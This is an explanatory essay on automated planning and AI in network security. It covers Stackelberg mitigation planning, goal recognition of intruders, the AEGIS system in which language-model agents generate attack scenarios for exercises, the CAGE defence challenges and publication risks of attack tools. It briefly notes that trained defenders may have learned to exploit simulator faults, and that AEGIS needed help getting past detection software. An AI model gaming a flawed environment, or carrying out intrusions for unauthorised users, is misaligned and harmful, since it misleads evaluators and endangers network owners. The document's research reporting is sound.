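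Torralba, Speicher and colleagues reran the program on 213 of the security problems, with up to 512 possible fixes, in *Faster Stackelberg Planning via Symbolic Search and Information Sharing* (2021). It solved 201, but this is less impressive than it looks because the solved problems had only 1.26 sensible choices on average and never more than two. In about three quarters of them, the only sensible choice was to do nothing, because the available fixes either missed the attacker's best plan or couldn't make it worse for the attacker.

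The early model also required the attacker to reach every target, so protecting one target out of many counted as a complete defence. Torralba and colleagues gave each target its own value and had the attacker seek the highest net benefit. Of 234 such problems, the older program solved 180, and the best version of their new program, which reuses results between similar networks, solved 217. The new program did worse than the old one on the original security problems because its compact way of storing sets of states works poorly with so many variables.

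The 2017 work on mitigation used data that a company could collect. A commercial scanner lists the weaknesses on each machine, and a public database supplies their consequences and a rough rating of how hard each is to exploit. The program turns that rating into a probability of success of 0.2, 0.5 or 0.8. The user adds the connections between parts of the network and corrects the cost of each fix. A fix can have one cost for its first use and another for later uses, so the planner can compare an expensive patch that covers every machine with a cheap workaround that someone must repeat on each.

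The program solved more than half of the test cases within 30 minutes in networks of up to 800 machines, with an average of five weaknesses and five possible fixes per machine. These networks were also artificial, but their weaknesses came from the real database.

### What the planned fixes miss

To handle networks of this size, the program assumes that the attacker follows a single route and gives up if any step fails. A real intruder who fails at P can try Q. If the two routes succeed or fail independently, the intruder's chance of success in the example is 1 − 0.55 × 0.60 = 0.67, not 0.45. Fixing Q would lower that chance to 0.45, but the table shows no benefit from this fix. Finding the best attack with fallbacks was feasible only for networks of up to about 25 machines.

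Other simplifications make the attacker too strong. The database did not distinguish between attacks that give control of a machine and those that only alter data on it, so the model treats both as giving control.

A model that leaves out part of the network is a more serious problem, because the lowest-cost fix may not stop the intruder. In the earlier example, an unrecorded machine between W and D would let the intruder bypass the fixes to P and Q. Fixing D costs 2 more but works whichever machines can reach D. A defender who doubts the map may therefore prefer to fix D, but the planner will not suggest this because it treats the map as complete. The list of attacks is just as uncertain. *A Survey on Penetration Path Planning in Automated Penetration Testing* describes the attacker's possible actions as inherently infinite and constantly evolving.

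The model also covers only one exchange, in which the attacker sees every fix before choosing a plan. This assumption is cautious for software updates but suits decoys less well, since a fake machine works only if the intruder takes it for a real one. Speicher and colleagues point out that a defender may do better by choosing decoy positions at random.

### Recognising an intruder's goal

Once an intruder is inside a network, the defender wants to know the attacker's goal. *Probabilistic Plan Recognition Using Off-the-Shelf Classical Planners* (Ramírez and Geffner, 2010) describes this problem as "planning in reverse", because the observer starts with some of the steps and looks for the goal.

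Their method rests on the idea that people tend to choose cheap plans over expensive ones. If the cheapest plan for a goal includes the steps the defender has seen, those steps are evidence for that goal. If the steps would be a detour, they are evidence against it. For a possible goal G and a sequence of observed steps O, the method computes

Δ = cost(G, with O) − cost(G, without O)

P(O | G) = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(β × Δ))

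The first cost is that of the cheapest plan for G that includes the observed steps in order, with any others in between. The second is that of the cheapest plan for G that does not. P(O | G) is the probability of seeing O if the goal is G. The positive number β sets how strongly the agent prefers cheap plans, and if it is close to zero, the observations say almost nothing about the goal. The probability of each goal is then

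P(G | O) = P(O | G) × P(G) ÷ P(O)

where P(G) is its probability before anyone saw anything, and dividing by P(O) makes the results add up to 1.

In the larger network from the discussion of lowest-cost attacks, W connects to P, Q and R. An intruder can take D from P or Q, and E from Q or R. Taking Q costs 3, taking P or R costs 2, and taking any other machine costs 1. The intruder's goal may be D, E or both, and these three possibilities are equally likely at first. β is 1.

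| Goal | Δ if intruder takes P | Probability | Δ if intruder takes Q | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| D | −1 | 65% | 1 | 21% |
| E | 2 | 11% | 1 | 21% |
| D and E | 1 | 24% | −1 | 58% |

If an intruder takes P, that suggests the target is D. Taking Q suggests that the intruder wants both targets, because Q is a poor way to reach either one alone. Taking W doesn't help the defender identify the intruder's goal, since every plan includes it.

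Ramírez and Geffner's method for recognising an agent's goal runs a planner twice for each possible goal. It adds a fact that becomes true once the agent has completed the observed steps in order, then looks for one plan in which that fact is true and one in which it is false, so any classical planner can be used. An earlier version accepted a goal only if the observations fitted an optimal plan for it, so a single wasted step could rule out every goal.

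One of their six tests was about computer intrusion. A hacker tries to gain access to servers, vandalise them, steal information from them, or combine these attacks. The test had up to 20 machines, nine possible actions on each machine, and about 15 possible goals, and the plans had around 20 steps.

| Share of steps observed | Right goal among the most likely | Average number of goals tied as most likely |
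|---|---|---|
| 10% | always | 1.8 |
| 30% | always | 1.13 |
| 50% or more | always | 1 |

Each row averages results from 15 problems, using an optimal planner that took between 26 seconds and about three minutes per problem. LAMA, stopping at its first plan, took four to six seconds and did almost as well. But in a puzzle about spelling words with blocks, this faster method never ranked the right goal among the most likely when it had seen only 10% of the steps.

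The intrusion test favoured the method because the hackers' steps came from optimal plans, which real intruders rarely follow, and because an action against one server is strong evidence that the goal involves that server. The first steps would reveal less about the goal on a network where many routes share the same intermediate machines. *Removing Planner Bias in Goal Recognition Through Multi-Plan Dataset Generation* (2026) addresses the related problem that test data made with a planner reflects that planner's choices.

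In *New goal recognition algorithms using attack graphs*, Mirsky, Shalom and colleagues (2019) later adapted the method to handle missing and false observations. They also introduced two algorithms that compare distances instead of running a planner. These were faster and more accurate than the planning-based algorithms, and could run in nearly real time.

Ramírez and Geffner assume that the agent knows the whole network from the start and does not mind being watched. Real intruders explore, and a step that looks like evidence for a goal may be a mistake. An intruder may also mislead the observer on purpose. In the example, an intruder who wants E can take P first, at an extra cost of 2, and the defender will then give E a probability of 11%. Software that tries everything it can reach is also hard to interpret because it takes steps towards every goal at once.

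*Modeling Behavioral Preferences of Cyber Adversaries Using Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2025) relaxes the assumption that every attacker prefers the same low-effort plans. It uses forensic records of attacks to infer the preferences that would explain them, and finds that these preferences differ between attackers.

### Generating attacks for training

Security teams also practise against staged attacks, which take experts a long time to design. Two attack scenarios for CIDeX 2025, a three-day exercise in Singapore, required up to 30 person-months. In *AEGIS*, Tung, Shi and colleagues (2026), who work at a test centre of the Singapore Armed Forces, describe a system that shortens the design work to days.

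Tung and colleagues first tested two existing language-model agents on the 46-machine network, both running Claude Sonnet 4.5, for three runs each. One never gained access to any machine. The other gained access to one in every run, but its connection kept failing and it never moved on to a second. The agents dismissed attacks without trying them, searched too narrowly, and did not prepare for foreseeable problems.

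AEGIS avoids much of this because the organisers of an exercise own the network and can inspect every machine. It first records the software on each machine and which machines can connect to each other. Language models then search public sources for known attacks, and an agent tests each one separately against its target. The attacks that work form an attack graph.

The final stage uses Monte Carlo tree search to search this graph for a route to a goal the organisers choose. This kind of search usually runs thousands of simulated trials, but here every trial is a real attack that takes 10 to 20 minutes. AEGIS therefore starts with estimates based on how reliably each attack worked on its own, and updates them as it goes. If an attack fails, AEGIS goes back and tries another, and does not repeat the failed one from the same position.

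Six defending teams each faced two attacks designed by people and one generated by AEGIS, without knowing which was which. Of the 129 participants, 75 gave usable ratings of how much they had learned and how engaging, believable and challenging each attack was. Average ratings differed by at most 0.04 points on a seven-point scale. Tung and colleagues had decided to treat differences of less than half a standard deviation as unimportant, and the data rule out differences of more than about a quarter of a standard deviation.

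The generated and human attacks differed despite their similar ratings. The generated ones took over three or four machines, and the human ones took over 11 and 28. AEGIS did not try to keep its access over time or spread to many machines at once, and it needed human help to get past detection software. The participants rated their own learning, and nobody tested whether they defended a network better afterwards.

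Inside access has become less necessary since the first test, because later models such as GPT-6 Astra have completed whole ranges without it. Inside access still lets organisers check in advance that an attack will work on the day. AEGIS also served the purpose of a penetration test by finding open connections and default passwords that the organisers had accidentally left in the network.

### The CAGE challenges

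Researchers have also tried to automate network defence. The CAGE challenges are public competitions organised by the Technical Cooperation Program (TTCP), a defence research partnership between Australia, Canada, New Zealand, the United Kingdom and the United States. According to TTCP's *CAGE Challenge* page, the first ran from August 2021 to February 2022. Entrants submit a program that protects a simulated network by removing intruders while keeping services available to users. The defender sees only part of what happens, so the problem resembles a POMDP. Most entrants have used reinforcement learning instead of computing a plan.

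Team Mindrake, which won the first challenge, reports its scores in *Autonomous Network Defence using Reinforcement Learning* (2024). The best possible score is 0, and the defender loses 10 points for each step during which an intruder controls the most important server. Over 100 steps, the team averaged −8.09 against an attacker that heads straight for that server and −4.58 against one that explores the network first.

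Mindrake concludes that on average the server is never compromised, but the scores do not establish this because an average can hide rare, severe failures. If the intruder held the server for 16 steps in one run out of 20 and did no other damage, the average would be −8. The third attacker in the test did nothing, and the winner's perfect score against it counted for a third of the final result.

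The second challenge, in 2022, became the most widely studied, but *CybORG++* (2024) reports faults in its simulator. Some of the defender's actions did not work as intended, only certain attacks reliably lowered the score, and the defender sometimes received no sign of a successful attack. A program trained in it may have learned to exploit these faults. *Interpreting Agent Behaviors in Reinforcement-Learning-Based Cyber-Battle Simulation Platforms* (Claypoole, Cheung and colleagues, 2025), a study of two entries, notes that the attackers followed fixed rules. A good score is therefore weak evidence of how a program would perform against an opponent that changes its plan.

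*Structural Generalization in Autonomous Cyber Incident Response with Message-Passing Neural Networks* (2024) adds that the developers described a version running on virtual machines but released only the simulator. Outside researchers therefore can't use the official software to check whether a winning defender would work against real programs.

The third challenge moved to a network of drones, and the fourth requires several defending programs to cooperate with little communication. *Large Language Models are Autonomous Cyber Defenders* (2025) presents the first combination of language models and learned defenders in the fourth challenge. When DST Group, the Australian government's defence research agency, announced that challenge, it wrote that the field needed more research before automated defence could become an operational capability.

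### Whether publishing attack planners helps attackers

A program that finds routes into a network for its owner can also find them for an intruder. Tung and colleagues respond that AEGIS needs administrative credentials for the network, that it uses only attacks that are already public, and that they have withheld its source code. The need for credentials is a persuasive safeguard for the system as a whole, since anyone who has them already controls the machines. It is less persuasive for individual components, some of which Tung and colleagues believe could become ready-made attack tools. They withheld the code for that reason, but they did publish their prompts and a description of the search.

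Torralba and colleagues, by contrast, released the code of their Stackelberg planner. The risk is much smaller because the planner returns a list of abstract steps and cannot carry them out. It also needs a full map of the network, which the defender can produce with a scanner but the intruder has to piece together. No published account of an AI-run attack mentions a classical planner, which is weak evidence that such planners have done little harm.

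Language-model agents remove much of the defender's advantage because they collect facts about the network as they go. The NCSC reported in November 2026 that attackers had already adopted agent software written for authorised testing. Tung and colleagues accept that AI currently favours attackers, but argue that defenders can close the gap by continuously searching their own networks, using inside access that intruders lack. Searching helps only if someone then fixes the weaknesses it finds, and a company that takes months to update a server gains little from quickly finding a route to it.

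The evidence supports different publication rules for planners and attack agents. Publishing a planner that works on a model of a network gives attackers little they can use. Withholding the code of a complete agent that finds and carries out attacks is a reasonable precaution, because publishing it would give attackers a working tool.
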